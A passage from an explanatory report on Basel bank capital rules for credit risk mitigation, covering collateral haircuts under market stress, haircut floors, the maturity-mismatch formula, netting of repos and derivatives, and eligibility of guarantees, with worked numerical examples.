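| 5 business days | 10.6% | 14.1% | 18% |
| 10 business days | 15.0% | 20.0% | 23% |
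| 20 business days | 21.2% | 28.3% | 31% |

The old haircuts, then in force, failed by a wide margin. The present ones would also have failed, but by only a few percentage points. Since 1987 the index has fallen by more than 20% in ten business days three times, in October 1987, October 2008 and March 2020. A haircut set at 99% confidence would have failed about ten times in that period, so 20% is a cautious figure for the index as a whole.

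The main-index haircut is less cautious for single shares, which borrowers often pledge. Boeing's shares get this haircut because the company is in the S&P 500, and they lost more than half their value in the ten business days to 18 March 2020.

Losses on company bonds came closer to the haircuts. American investment-grade bonds overall lost roughly 15% in the two weeks to 20 March, before the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy them. Many were similar to the bonds in the running example. The 12% ten-day haircut would have been too small, but the 17.0% haircut for a secured loan would have covered the fall.

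Government bonds did not protect lenders as well as usual. The yield on 30-year United States Treasury bonds rose from about 1.0% on 9 March to about 1.8% on 18 March as investors sold them to raise cash. A bond with a 2% coupon would have lost about 16% in seven business days, four times its ten-day haircut of 4%. The haircut was therefore too low for the longest bonds even in the world's most heavily traded government bond market, two and a half years before the gilt crisis.

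### When haircuts rise in a crisis

Lenders set the haircuts in repo contracts separately from the ones supervisors use to calculate capital, and can change them whenever a repo comes up for renewal. In a sample of repos between dealers studied by the Yale economists Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick, the average haircut on securitisations rose from zero in early 2007 to almost 50% in late 2008. In a survey by the Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central banks, the haircut on AAA-rated structured products for the strongest borrowers rose from 10% in June 2007 to 100% in June 2009, which meant lenders would not accept the securities at all. The Basel II haircut for AAA-rated securitisations with more than five years to run was still 8%, and Basel III later doubled it.

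Rising haircuts can make a crisis worse. Suppose an investment fund holds €100 million of shares, bought with €94 million of borrowed money and €6 million of its own. If lenders raise the haircut from 6% to 16%, the fund's €6 million supports only €37.5 million of shares. The fund must find another €10 million or sell €62.5 million of shares, even if prices have not moved. Its sales push prices down, which raises measured volatility, and lenders that base their haircuts on recent volatility raise them again.

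Banks' own haircut estimates under Basel II could have had a similar effect on capital requirements. The S&P 500's typical daily move was about 0.8% in 2019, which gives a 99% ten-day haircut of about 6%, and about 2.2% in 2020, which gives about 16%. A bank that updated its data quarterly would have needed more capital against the same loans soon after the worst of the fall, and might have tightened its terms for borrowers as a result.

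A fixed table avoids this jump, but it does not change when risk rises. Yields were already unusually volatile before the gilt crisis. A bank that had observed typical moves of 0.08 percentage points a day would have estimated a haircut of about 12% for the 30-year gilt, which is three times the figure in the table but still well short of 22%. Banks also learn where a fixed table is too generous and have years to take advantage of it. The corporate bond haircuts that the Committee proposed in 2001 lasted until the 2017 reforms.

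A compromise is to calculate a fixed haircut from a long period that includes a crisis. Haircuts are then higher than necessary in calm years, so they need to rise less in bad ones. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, recommended this for haircuts in repo contracts. The main drawback is that borrowing becomes more expensive in normal times.

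However, lenders may leave even when haircuts are stable. Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker studied the American tri-party repo market, in which a clearing bank holds the collateral for both sides. Haircuts there barely moved during the crisis, even for the investment bank Lehman Brothers in its last days, but many lenders stopped lending to it. Repo lenders can leave overnight, and a rule about haircuts can only reduce the funding lost when haircuts rise.

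### Minimum haircut floors

In 2014 the Financial Stability Board proposed minimum haircuts for some repos, to limit borrowing by funds outside the banking system in good times. The Basel Committee's *Minimum haircut floors for securities financing transactions* turned this proposal into a capital rule. The rule covers cash that a bank lends, against securities other than government bonds, to a counterparty that is not supervised like a bank, such as a hedge fund. It also covers lending such a counterparty better securities in exchange for worse ones. Trades through a clearing house, trades with central banks and some forms of securities lending are exempt.

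| Collateral | Companies and other issuers | Securitisations |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds up to 1 year, and floating-rate notes | 0.5% | 1% |
| Bonds of 1 to 5 years | 1.5% | 4% |
| Bonds of 5 to 10 years | 3% | 6% |
| Bonds over 10 years | 4% | 7% |
| Main-index shares | 6% | Not applicable |
| Other assets in scope | 10% | Not applicable |

The haircut here is the extra collateral as a share of the loan. If a hedge fund borrows €100 million against €104 million of 12-year company bonds, the haircut is 4% and the deal just meets the minimum. If it pledges only €103 million, the bank must treat the whole deal as an unsecured loan. With A-rated bonds, daily remargining and a 100% risk weight for the fund, the minimum capital would rise from €0.86 million to €8 million. A bank will almost always ask for the extra €1 million of collateral instead, which is the purpose of the rule.

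When the parties exchange securities, the bank combines the two floors. In the Committee's example, a bank exchanges €102 million of ten-year company bonds for €104 million of shares. The combined floor is 1.06 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or 2.91%. The actual haircut is 1.96%, so the deal does not meet the floor.

The floors are far below the supervisory haircuts and are not meant to cover losses. Under them, a fund with €4 million of its own money could still hold €104 million of long-dated corporate bonds, 26 times its stake. Government bonds are exempt, although the gilt crisis and the Treasury sales of March 2020 both involved them. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research found in a pilot survey of American repos that bypass clearing houses that more than 70% of the lending against Treasury securities had no haircut.

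Adoption of the floors has been uneven. The European Banking Authority advised in 2019 against introducing them before further study, and the European Union left them out when it adopted the final Basel III rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority also proposed omitting them in 2022. American regulators included them in a July 2023 draft that they have since replaced. One objection is that a country acting alone would mainly move the business to foreign banks or non-bank lenders. The Basel text does not require a country to apply the capital rule if it prohibits its banks from making such deals below the floors. Market regulators could apply a similar ban to every lender, which would leave less room for business to move.

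### What the method needs

The Basel Committee wrote in 2001 that a haircut is supposed to convert collateral into an equivalent amount of cash, and that this requires an objective and reliable market price. The price must also be updated often. An office building that a surveyor values once a year shows no daily volatility because nobody measures its price daily, so the method would give it a very small haircut, even though its owner might wait months for a buyer.

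A long record matters because the haircut describes a rare event. One year of prices contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, so it will probably not include a single one-in-a-hundred fall. Seeing ten of them would take about forty years. Because of this, banks and supervisors measure daily moves and scale them up, which works only if large moves resemble small ones. The Basel Committee's earlier rules gave pegged currencies as an example of misleading data and required banks to add stress tests. The Swiss central bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs for over three years, then abandoned the policy on 15 January 2015. The euro lost roughly 15% against the franc that day, almost twice the 8% currency haircut.

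Finally, there must be buyers when the bank wants to sell. Price histories come from markets that were open, so they are a poor guide to prices when everyone is selling. In 2020 and 2022 central banks stepped in to buy bonds that normally trade easily. The present table relies partly on that support, particularly for government bonds. Rather than estimate a 99th-percentile fall for assets that lack regular prices or ready buyers, the Committee excludes them or applies a round figure, such as the 40% for receivables.

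## Adjusting for protection that ends before the loan

Haircuts allow for protection losing value, but protection can also end before the loan does. If a guarantee lasts three years and the loan lasts four, the guarantor owes nothing when the borrower defaults in the fourth year. The Basel Committee calls this a maturity mismatch, meaning that the protection has a shorter residual maturity (time left to run) than the loan. Under the simple approach to collateral, a bank cannot count such protection, but under the other methods it can count part of it.

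Banks often have good reasons to buy protection that ends before the loan. The Basel Committee's *Industry Views on Credit Risk Mitigation* (2000), a survey of more than 50 banks and trade associations, found that credit derivatives lasting over five years were particularly hard to arrange. Some banks were also worried about a borrower only for the next year or so. The Committee wrote in 2001 that it wanted to treat such partial hedging prudently without discouraging it.

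### Measuring how long each side lasts

The bank has to assume the longest possible life for the loan and the shortest possible life for the protection. These are called effective maturities, and they can differ from the maturities stated in the contracts.

The bank measures the loan's effective maturity as the longest possible time until the borrower is due to pay, including any grace period. If the company in the running example can extend its four-year loan by a year, the effective maturity is five years, so a four-year guarantee is too short even though the two contracts have the same stated end date. A 30-day grace period has a similar but smaller effect.

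The main complication in working out how long the protection lasts is a call option, which is a right to end the contract early on a fixed date. If the protection seller has this right, the rules treat the protection as ending on the first call date, however unlikely the seller is to use the option. A seller's right to cancel at any time would disqualify the protection. If the bank has the call option, the rules use the first call date only when the bank has a strong incentive to end the contract then, for example because the price of the protection rises on that date.

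Suppose the bank pays 0.5% a year for a four-year guarantee of €60 million, and the fee rises to 2% after two years, when the bank may cancel. The annual cost would rise from €300,000 to €1.2 million, so the bank will probably cancel. The guarantee therefore counts as lasting two years. Without this rule, a bank could add two expensive years that it never intended to use and collect the capital relief for all four. The Committee does not say how much the fee must rise to create a strong incentive to cancel, so the bank and its supervisor must judge the less obvious cases.

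### The two entry conditions

Protection that ends before the loan counts only if its original maturity was at least one year and it has at least three months left. These conditions don't apply to protection that lasts as long as the loan.

The one-year condition has a large effect on short loans. SAMA's *Maturity Mismatch*, a page in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, notes that protection for a loan of less than a year must match the loan's maturity to count. For a 13-month loan, a 12-month guarantee gets 90% credit under the formula below, and an 11-month guarantee gets none. The Committee does not explain the condition in the chapter, but the condition stops banks from using a series of very short contracts to reduce the requirement on a longer loan.

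### The formula

The Central Bank of Bahrain writes out the Basel formula in *CA-4.6.4* (2008):

Pa = P × (t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25)

P is the amount of protection after any haircuts, and Pa is the amount recognized after adjusting for the protection's shorter term. T is the time left on the loan in years, capped at five. t is the time left on the protection in years, capped at T.

The 0.25 is three months expressed in years. Subtracting it from t brings the credit down to zero when the protection has three months left. Subtracting it from T as well keeps full credit for protection that lasts as long as the loan. Because T is capped at five years, protection with at least five years left gets full credit however long the loan is. The formula for loans under the internal ratings-based approach also stops adding capital for maturity after five years.

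Now suppose a bank with a 30% risk weight guarantees €60 million of the €100 million loan. If the guarantee lasts the full four years, the whole €60 million counts:

risk-weighted assets = €60m × 30% + €40m × 100% = €58m

minimum capital = €58m × 8% = €4.64m

If it lasts three years, the formula reduces the cover first:

Pa = €60m × (3 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25) = €44m

risk-weighted assets = €44m × 30% + €56m × 100% = €69.2m

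minimum capital = €69.2m × 8% = €5.54m

The missing year therefore adds €0.9 million to the bank's capital requirement from the first day. With the step-up in the earlier example, t would be two years, only €28 million of the protection would count, and the requirement would be €6.43 million.

If one guarantor's cover ends in stages, the bank must treat each stage as separate protection. A guarantee of €30 million for four years and another of €30 million for two years give €30 million plus €14 million of credit. The total is again €44 million, because the credit rises in a straight line with t.

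The same adjustment applies to collateral under the comprehensive approach. The company's €60 million of A-rated bonds are worth €49.8 million after the haircut. If the company pledges them for only three years, €36.5 million counts and the requirement rises from €4.01 million to €5.08 million. The adjustment depends on the length of the pledge, even though the bonds have seven years left.

### How the credit runs down

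The bank has to repeat the calculation as time passes. The table follows the three-year guarantee, and compares the present rule with the Committee's 2001 proposal, which multiplied the protection by t/T and gave no credit once it had less than a year left:

| Time since the start | Guarantee left | Loan left | Cover that counts now | Capital now | Capital, 2001 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
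| 0 | 3 years | 4 years | €44.0m | €5.54m | €5.48m |
| 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | €38.2m | €5.86m | €5.76m |
| 2 years | 1 year | 2 years | €25.7m | €6.56m | €6.32m |
| 2 years 3 months | 9 months | 1 year 9 months | €20.0m | €6.88m | €8m |
| 2 years 6 months | 6 months | 1 year 6 months | €12.0m | €7.33m | €8m |
| 2 years 9 months | 3 months | 1 year 3 months | €0 | €8m | €8m |

The decline speeds up because the guarantee covers a shrinking share of the loan's remaining life. The bank loses €5.8 million of credit in the first year and €25.7 million in the nine months before the cut-off. Under the 2001 proposal, it would have lost €30 million of credit in a single day when the guarantee had a year left. The present formula avoids that sudden loss, and the three-month cut-off removes no credit because the credit has already reached zero.

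Recognized protection can still fall steeply when the mismatch is small. If the guarantee ends one month before the loan, €40 million of the €60 million counts when the loan has six months left. Two months later, none of it counts, although the guarantee still covers three of the loan's remaining four months. A guarantee lasting one month longer would have kept full credit to the end, so a bank should be willing to pay well for that month.

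### What the formula assumes about defaults

If the company were equally likely to default at any time in the four years, a three-year guarantee would cover 75% of the possible defaults. The formula gives 73%, so it roughly matches an even spread of defaults. The result is slightly lower because the formula subtracts three months from both the guarantee's term and the loan's.

Defaults do not usually follow that pattern. Highly rated companies seldom fail soon after they borrow, and their risk tends to grow over time. Weak companies that survive the early years often become safer. Suppose a strong company's chance of default is 0.2% in the first year of a four-year loan, then 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%. A three-year guarantee covers only 60% of that risk. For a weak company with chances of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, it covers 90%. The formula therefore gives the guarantee too much credit for the strong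 company and too little for the weak one.

The €44 million is also an average that never occurs on a single loan. The guarantor will owe the bank up to €60 million if the company defaults in the first three years and nothing if it defaults in the fourth. Like the 8% requirement, the average makes sense across many loans to different borrowers.

A more basic objection is that capital should cover the losses of the coming year, and a guarantee with two years left covers all of that year. In the 2000 survey, a few banks argued for full relief until the last day of protection, provided the bank managed its risks well. In the example, the requirement would stay at €4.64 million for three years and then rise to €8 million overnight. Other banks suggested raising the requirement in steps over the last 12 months. That would fit the one-year view better than the present formula and still give the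 bank time to find capital. The formula starts raising the requirement earlier, which is more cautious but makes a bank hold extra capital against a gap that is years away.

### Loans longer than five years

Because of the five-year maximum, the formula ignores how much longer than five years a loan lasts:

| Guarantee | Credit on a 5-year loan | Credit on a 10-year loan | 10-year loan if there were no maximum |
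|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 58% | 58% | 28% |
| 4 years | 79% | 79% | 38% |
| 5 years | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| 7 years | 100% | 100% | 69% |

A five-year guarantee on a ten-year loan gets full credit at first, although it covers only half the loan's life. A year later, the guarantee has four years left and the credit drops to 79%.

One argument for the five-year maximum is that the banks in the survey worried less about gaps that began far in the future. Another, noted in the survey, is that strictly proportional credit would treat a five-year hedge on a ten-year loan like a one-year hedge on a two-year loan, although the bank with the one-year hedge has much less time to find a replacement. Under the present formula, the five-year hedge gets 100% credit and the one-year hedge gets 43%. The maximum also suited most of the banks surveyed, which had preferred a charge that supervisors would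 waive for protection with long enough left to run.

### Protection that banks expect to renew

The formula gives no credit for past renewals. If the bank in the example bought a new one-year guarantee every year, it would have cover throughout the loan. But only 20% of the first guarantee would count on the day it began, and none of it would count after nine months. The second and third would start at 27% and 43% and also fall to zero. Only the last, which ends with the loan, would count in full.

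This is harsh on a bank that has renewed its guarantees without difficulty for years, but reasonable for a loan to a single company. A guarantor can check the borrower's latest accounts before renewing, and will charge more or refuse if the company is in trouble, so the bank is most likely to lose the guarantee when it most needs it.

The opposite problem arises when protection lasts as long as the loans but the bank plans to keep lending. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of loans, with the same proportion guaranteed as in the example, and all the loans and guarantees end on the same day. The guarantees get full credit until then, and the minimum capital is €464 million. If the bank renews the loans but cannot renew the guarantees, it will need €800 million the next day. The formula does not account for this risk because it uses the end date of the present loan, not that of its replacement.

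Supervisors call this roll-over risk, and most of their recent comments on it concern synthetic risk transfers. In these deals a bank keeps a pool of loans and pays investors, often credit funds, to bear part of the losses. Babu, Chui and Stephanou (2026) estimate in *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* that such deals protected almost €800 billion of loans at the end of 2024. The deals last three to five years on average, so banks that depend on them must regularly go back to investors for new protection.

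For these pools, supervisors generally set T to the longest time left on any loan, according to the Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026). If a pool of three-year loans with three-year protection contains a single five-year loan, the credit for the whole pool falls from 100% to 58%. Banks therefore watch for borrowers who extend their loans, and may remove those loans from the pool.

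This rule does not help when the whole pool matures and the bank wants to lend again. Protection may then be scarce or expensive, particularly in a recession, and the bank would have to lend less or accept a lower capital ratio. In the United Kingdom, the ten largest sellers of protection have recently accounted for nearly 60% of volumes, so losing a few of them could make a large difference. *Roll over, SRTs*, a report in Risk, quotes a European Central Bank warning that banks need to refinance these deals more often than traditional securitisations when the protection ends before the loans.

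Babu and colleagues found no case in which the problem had occurred, even during market turbulence. They credit the good performance of the loans, staggered expiry dates, and dedicated funds that keep buying under stress. The average relief at the banks they studied was also small, at about 0.43 percentage points of common equity, though it exceeded one point at a few. However, the market has not yet been through a long credit downturn, when investors would have the most reason to leave.

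Some supervisors already address roll-over risk, the risk that a bank cannot renew its protection when it ends. The Prudential Regulation Authority has stressed that banks should include this risk in their capital planning. Sweden's supervisor goes further. According to the Basel Committee, it requires extra capital for roll-over risk if securitisation deals shift a bank's capital ratio by at least half a percentage point within a year, or if securitised loans exceed 15% of the bank's exposure in the relevant categories. The Swedish requirement depends on how heavily the whole bank relies on renewing its protection, which a formula for individual loans cannot measure.

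## Recognising netting agreements

Netting lets a bank hold capital against the difference between what a customer owes it and what it owes the customer. The calculation is a single subtraction for loans and deposits, but repos need a longer formula because the prices of many securities can move while the bank closes its trades.

### Loans and deposits

Suppose the company in the running example keeps €30 million on deposit with the bank for the whole life of the loan. The Committee enters the deposit in the comprehensive approach's formula as if it were cash collateral, with a haircut of zero. The example loan then counts as €70 million, and the minimum capital is €5.6 million instead of €8 million. The company does not have to pledge the account. The bank relies on its right to set the deposit against the loan, and it must meet four conditions:

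- It has a well-founded legal basis for concluding that the agreement is enforceable in every relevant country, even if the customer is bankrupt.
- It can tell at any time which loans and deposits the agreement covers.
- It monitors and controls its roll-off risk, which here is the risk that the deposit leaves before the customer repays the loan.
- It monitors and controls the exposure on a net basis.

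The third condition matters because customers can move deposits more easily than pledged bonds. The adjustment for maturity mismatches also applies to deposits. If the company fixes its deposit for three years, only €22 million counts against the four-year loan, and the requirement is €6.24 million. Read strictly, the rules give no credit for an ordinary current account that the customer can empty at any time, because protection that ends before the loan does must have an original maturity of at least a year.

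If the €30 million were a dollar deposit, the currency haircut would reduce it to €27.6 million and leave a requirement of €5.79 million. This assumes daily revaluation and a ten-day holding period. Secured loans have a longer holding period of 20 days, so the same dollars pledged as collateral would leave a requirement of €5.87 million.

Even a contract that obliges the customer to keep the money in place may not be enough. *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), one of the March 2026 proposals, by the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, warns that when a bank is under stress, borrowers may withdraw deposits they had promised to maintain, since the bank's deposit systems may not record the promise. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, some of whose loan contracts required them to bank there, withdrew $42 billion in one day. Such withdrawals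 reduce a bank's funding and raise its net exposure to its borrowers at the same time. The agencies would therefore require a bank to show that it can protect and enforce its rights over financial collateral, including deposits.

### What a master agreement for repos must do

The Basel Committee also recognises master netting agreements for securities financing transactions, which are mainly repos and securities lending. The bank nets its deals with each counterparty separately. The agreement must let the non-defaulting party promptly terminate and close out every transaction after a default. It must combine the gains and losses, including the value of collateral, into a single amount that one party owes the other. It must also allow the prompt sale or set-off of collateral. All these rights must be enforceable in each relevant country, even if the counterparty is bankrupt.

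Suppose a bank has two repos with the same counterparty. In the first, it lends €100 million in cash against €101 million of seven-year, top-rated government bonds. In the second, it borrows €50 million in cash against €51 million of a different issue of the same kind. If the counterparty fails, the bank can sell the first bonds for €101 million, €1 million more than it is owed. In the second repo, it keeps the €50 million in cash but has handed over bonds worth €1 million more.

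With a valid netting agreement, the two amounts cancel. Without one, the bankruptcy administrator can demand the €1 million the bank owes on the first deal and leave the bank to claim the €1 million it is owed on the second alongside other creditors. If those creditors recover 30 cents on the euro, the bank loses €0.7 million. Lawyers call this cherry-picking, because the administrator enforces the contracts that favour the failed firm and abandons the others.

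### The netting formula

The formula adds an allowance for price changes to today's difference between what the bank has given and what it has received:

E* = max{0, ΣE − ΣC + 0.4 × net exposure + 0.6 × gross exposure / √N + Σ(Efx × Hfx)}

ΣE is the total value of the cash and securities the bank has lent or posted, and ΣC is the total value of what it has received. The bank multiplies its net position in each security issue by that issue's haircut. Net exposure is the sum of these products when securities lent offset securities received, and gross exposure is the sum without offsetting. N is the number of issues, excluding any position smaller than a tenth of the largest. Efx is the net position in each currency other than the settlement currency, and Hfx is the currency haircut.

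For repos with daily remargining, the 4% haircut on the bonds shrinks to 2.83%. The two deals then give:

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Given minus received | (€100m + €51m) − (€101m + €50m) | €0 |
| Net exposure | 0.4 × (€101m − €51m) × 2.83% | €0.57m |
| Gross exposure | 0.6 × (€101m + €51m) × 2.83% / √2 | €1.82m |
| Currency | Everything is in euros | €0 |
| **Exposure after netting** | | **€2.39m** |

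Without netting, the bank would calculate the exposure on each deal separately, as €1.86 million and €2.44 million, for a total of €4.30 million. If the counterparty is a bank with a 30% risk weight, netting lowers the minimum capital from about €103,000 to €57,000.

The effect can be larger when one deal has surplus collateral. If the bank had received €105 million of bonds in the first deal, that deal's exposure would be zero, but the surplus would reduce the second deal's exposure only if the bank could net. The total exposure would be €2.44 million without netting and zero with it.

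The currency term can be larger than all the other terms in the formula combined. If the bonds in the first deal were in dollars and the rest of the two deals in euros, the net dollar position would be €101 million. The five-day currency haircut of 5.66% would then add €5.71 million, bringing the exposure to €8.10 million.

### Why part of the gross amount stays in

The Committee describes the net term as an allowance for systematic risk, the price changes that affect all securities together. If yields rise and every government bond falls 2.83%, the bank loses €2.86 million on the bonds it holds but can replace the ones it handed over for €1.44 million less. Its net loss is €1.41 million after rounding.

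The gross term covers idiosyncratic risk, the price changes that affect only one issue. The bonds the bank holds might fall while the ones it must replace rise. These changes partly cancel across many issues, and for N independent positions of equal size, the typical total is the gross amount divided by √N. If the two banks had spread the same deals over ten issues instead of two, the exposure would be €1.38 million, and over fifty issues €0.93 million. It could not fall below the net term of €0.57 million, however many issues they used. If both deals used the same bond, the positions would offset directly and the exposure would be €1.41 million.

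Basel II added the haircuts on all the issues in full, with no allowance for diversification, so this example would have come to €4.30 million. The current American rule does the same, and the March 2026 proposals would replace it with the formula above.

The Committee does not explain in the chapter why the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the formula has some weaknesses. One is that N is the number of issues above the one-tenth cut-off, however much their sizes differ. Suppose a bank has received €100 million of a single bond with a 2.83% haircut, so that its gross term is €1.70 million. If it then lends nine other issues worth €11 million each, with the same haircut, the term falls to €1.07 million, although more securities can now move against the bank. Weighting each position by its size would give €1.79 million. If the nine positions were worth €9 million each, they would fall below the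 cut-off, N would be one, and the term would rise to €3.07 million. The American agencies ask in their proposal whether counting issues is the right measure of diversification.

A more serious weakness is that the net term lets any security offset any other. Suppose a bank lends €100 million of the government bonds and receives €80 million in cash and €20 million of main-index shares. The five-day haircuts are 2.83% on the bonds and 14.1% on the shares, or €2.83 million each, so the net exposure is zero and the formula gives €2.4 million. But in a panic investors often sell shares and buy government bonds, as they did in late 2008. The shares the bank holds would then lose value while the bonds it must replace rose in price. If both moved by their full haircuts, the loss would be €5.66 million, the same figure that the ordinary formula for a single deal would have given.

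When calculating capital, banks may ignore a netting agreement and treat each deal separately. This can make sense when the agreement includes a small deal with illiquid collateral, which lengthens the holding period for the whole set. Adding such a deal to the two repos in the example would take their netted exposure to €4.78 million, compared with €4.30 million without netting.

Banks can also net repos in the banking book against repos in the trading book, which contains positions held for short-term trading. To do so, they must revalue all the transactions daily, and the collateral must be eligible in the banking book.

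### How netting fails

Whether a netting agreement is enforceable can depend on the country. A large counterparty may trade through branches in London, Singapore and a country where no law firm will confirm that an administrator must respect the agreement. If the second repo in the example were with the third branch, the bank could not net it against the first, and the exposure would go back to €4.30 million.

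Some trades turn out to be outside the agreement. A trader may have used a different contract, or dealt with another company in the same group. In 2009 an American bankruptcy court refused to let the oil company Chevron set what it owed one SemGroup company against what two sister companies owed Chevron, although the contracts allowed it. The court held that the debts were not mutual, because they were between different legal entities. A bank's system may group such trades under one customer name and net them anyway, and the bank may not notice the mistake until the customer fails.

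Authorities may also suspend the right to terminate. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its counterparties ended most of their derivatives at once, which made the losses worse. In many countries, the authorities that handle failing banks can now suspend termination briefly while they move the contracts to a healthy bank. The suspension lasts until 5 p.m. on the next business day in the United States and until midnight on the next business day in the European Union.

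Read literally, the requirement that the bank be able to close out promptly conflicts with a stay. American regulators resolved this in the rules that impose these restrictions by amending the definition of a qualifying agreement so that the affected contracts could still belong to one, according to *Margin and Capital Requirements for Covered Swap Entities*, a proposal by the Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC, FCA and FHFA. That is reasonable, because the stay is short and the American authority must move all of a counterparty's contracts or none of them, which keeps the net amount intact. However, the Basel formula leaves out the effect of the delay, because a stay is not one of the events that lengthen the holding period. Two extra days would raise the exposure in the example from €2.39 million to €2.83 million.

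### Netting repos against derivatives

The Committee's netting formula covers only securities financing transactions. For derivatives, banks use the standardised approach for counterparty credit risk (SA-CCR), which adds the current cost of replacing the trades to an allowance for future changes and multiplies the sum by 1.4. A bank that has both repos and derivatives with one counterparty calculates an exposure for each and adds the two.

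This can overstate the risk of a hedged portfolio. Suppose an investment fund borrows €100 million from a bank against €102 million of government bonds and agrees to sell the same bonds to the bank at a fixed price in three months. If the bonds fall by 3%, the collateral is worth €98.94 million, which is €1.06 million less than the loan. But the fund has gained €3.06 million on the forward sale, which the bank owes it. If the fund defaults before either side has posted more collateral, a bank that can net across the two products owes €2 million and loses nothing. Without cross-product netting, the bank must pay the €3.06 million and claim the €1.06 million from the bankrupt fund.

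In the United States, a bank could already recognise this kind of netting if its supervisor let it use an internal model, according to ISDA's *Cross-product Netting Under the US Regulatory Capital Framework*. It could not do so under the standardised approach, which most large banks use. The March 2026 proposals would remove the internal models, as Simpson Thacher's memo explains, and allow this netting under the standardised approach.

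The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC would revise SA-CCR to recognise "qualifying cross-product master netting agreements" for transactions that do not go through a clearing house. The revised method would bring certain repos, including some with the bank's clients, into the same calculation as derivatives. Smaller banks that use an older method for derivatives would have to switch to SA-CCR to benefit. The haircut formula for repos would still apply only to netting sets containing a single type of product.

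The industry welcomed the principle but objected to the calculation. *Banks fear US cross-product capital relief will fall short*, a report in Risk, says that the proposal would treat repos as futures within SA-CCR, and quotes a reaction calling this "very conservative and not efficient". ISDA is concerned about clients who post less margin because their trades hedge each other. If the capital rules do not recognise the hedge to the same extent, the bank holds less collateral against a calculated exposure that has hardly fallen, and its capital requirement rises. In an article published by Mondo Visione, ISDA called the proposed method "overly blunt". ISDA expects the problem to grow as new rules push more trading in US government bonds through clearing houses.

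*ISDA SIFMA IIF Respond to 2026 US Basel III Proposal* (2026), a joint letter from three financial trade bodies, asks the agencies to add margin loans and cleared transactions, and argues that there is "no principled basis" for leaving them out. The case is stronger for margin loans, which are loans to investors secured on their securities. The agencies' haircut formula treats them like repos, so price risk cannot be the reason to exclude them. Cleared trades raise harder legal questions, because repos and futures often go through different clearing houses, each with its own default rules.

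FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade body, made similar requests. It also asked that a bank choosing cross-product netting for its risk-weighted assets not have to use it for the supplementary leverage ratio, which compares the bank's capital with its total exposure and ignores risk weights.

A bank may also join its standard agreements for repos and derivatives under a third, overarching agreement. The International Capital Market Association and ISLA, the trade body for securities lending, want the final rule to state that such an agreement qualifies. Their request seems reasonable if lawyers have examined the overarching agreement as carefully as the two beneath it. A court might enforce both standard agreements but refuse to combine their results, which would leave the bank with two net amounts and a capital requirement calculated as if there were one.

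## Recognising guarantees and credit derivatives

A guarantee or credit derivative gives the bank only a third party's promise, whereas collateral and netting rely on something the bank already controls. The Basel Committee's conditions therefore concern the wording of the contract and the provider's strength. If both meet the conditions, the protected part of the loan takes the provider's risk weight. If a bank with a 30% risk weight guaranteed the whole €100 million example loan, the lender's minimum capital would fall from €8 million to €2.4 million.

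### What the contract must promise

The Basel Committee applies five tests to guarantees and credit derivatives alike:

- The bank has a direct claim on the provider.
- The contract names the loans it covers, and the extent of the cover is "clearly defined and incontrovertible".
- The provider cannot revoke the contract unless the bank stops paying for it.
- The provider cannot cancel the cover on its own, change its length afterwards, or charge more because the borrower has weakened.
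- The contract is unconditional, meaning that nothing outside the bank's direct control could release the provider from paying promptly when the borrower does not.

A guarantee must also be an explicit, documented obligation. A parent company's letter saying that it intends to support its subsidiary gives the bank nothing to enforce, so it does not reduce the bank's capital requirement. The bank must be able to claim from the guarantor without first taking the borrower to court, because a lawsuit can last longer than the bank can wait for its money.

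Suppose the guarantor's lawyers send the bank a draft with some of these clauses in it:

| Clause in the draft | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The guarantor may cancel if the borrower's rating falls below BB | No credit |
| The fee rises each time the borrower's rating falls | No credit |
| The fee quadruples after two years, whatever happens to the borrower, and the bank may then cancel | Credit, but the cover probably counts as lasting two years |
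| The guarantor may cancel if the bank does not pay the fee | Full credit |
| The guarantor pays only after the bank has sued the borrower | No credit |
| The guarantor takes over the borrower's instalments instead of paying at once | Full credit |
| The guarantor covers principal but not interest | Credit for the principal only |

The ban on rising fees follows from the ban on cancelling. If a guarantor could raise its fee without limit as the borrower weakened, it could make the cover too expensive for the bank to keep. In the last row, the bank treats the interest as an unsecured loan to the borrower.

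### Who may provide protection

Protection may come from governments, public bodies, development banks, commercial banks, securities firms and other regulated financial companies, including insurers. Where national law allows the use of credit ratings, any other company with an external rating may also provide it, including the borrower's parent. Countries that bar ratings accept other companies only if the bank judges them investment grade, they or their parents have securities listed on an exchange, and their credit quality is not positively correlated with the loans they guarantee. If the guarantor belongs to the borrower's group, the bank must consider the credit risk of the whole group.

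Every provider needs a lower risk weight than the borrower, because the method only swaps one weight for the other. These are the results of a €60 million guarantee on the example loan:

| Guarantor | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-rated government | 0% | €3.2m |
| AA-rated bank | 20% | €4.16m |
| A-rated bank | 30% | €4.64m |
| A-rated company | 50% | €5.6m |
| BBB-rated company | 75% | €6.8m |
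| BB-rated company | 100% | €8m |

The 20% floor in the simple approach to collateral does not apply to guarantees, so a government's guarantee can earn more relief than its bonds. The rules are also more generous to weak companies as guarantors than as issuers of collateral. A BB-rated company's bonds are ineligible as collateral, but its guarantee would lower the requirement on a loan to a B-rated company, whose own risk weight is 150%. This makes some sense because a lender can claim the full sum from a guarantor but can sell a bond only for its market price, though the guarantor must still be solvent when the lender makes the claim.

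The Committee sets stricter rules for protection on securitisations. A company that is not a regulated financial firm must be rated at least BBB– now and must have been rated at least A– when it gave the protection. By 2008 the insurer AIG had sold roughly $380 billion of protection to banks, mostly European, that wanted capital relief. That year it survived only through a government rescue, and specialist bond insurers such as Ambac lost their top ratings.

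A government can also back another guarantor. Export credit agencies, for example, may guarantee loans to foreign buyers with their government's backing. The bank may treat such a loan as if the government had guaranteed it directly, provided the government's guarantee covers all the credit risk, both guarantees meet the operational tests, and the supervisor sees no historical evidence that the indirect cover is weaker.

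### What a credit derivative must add

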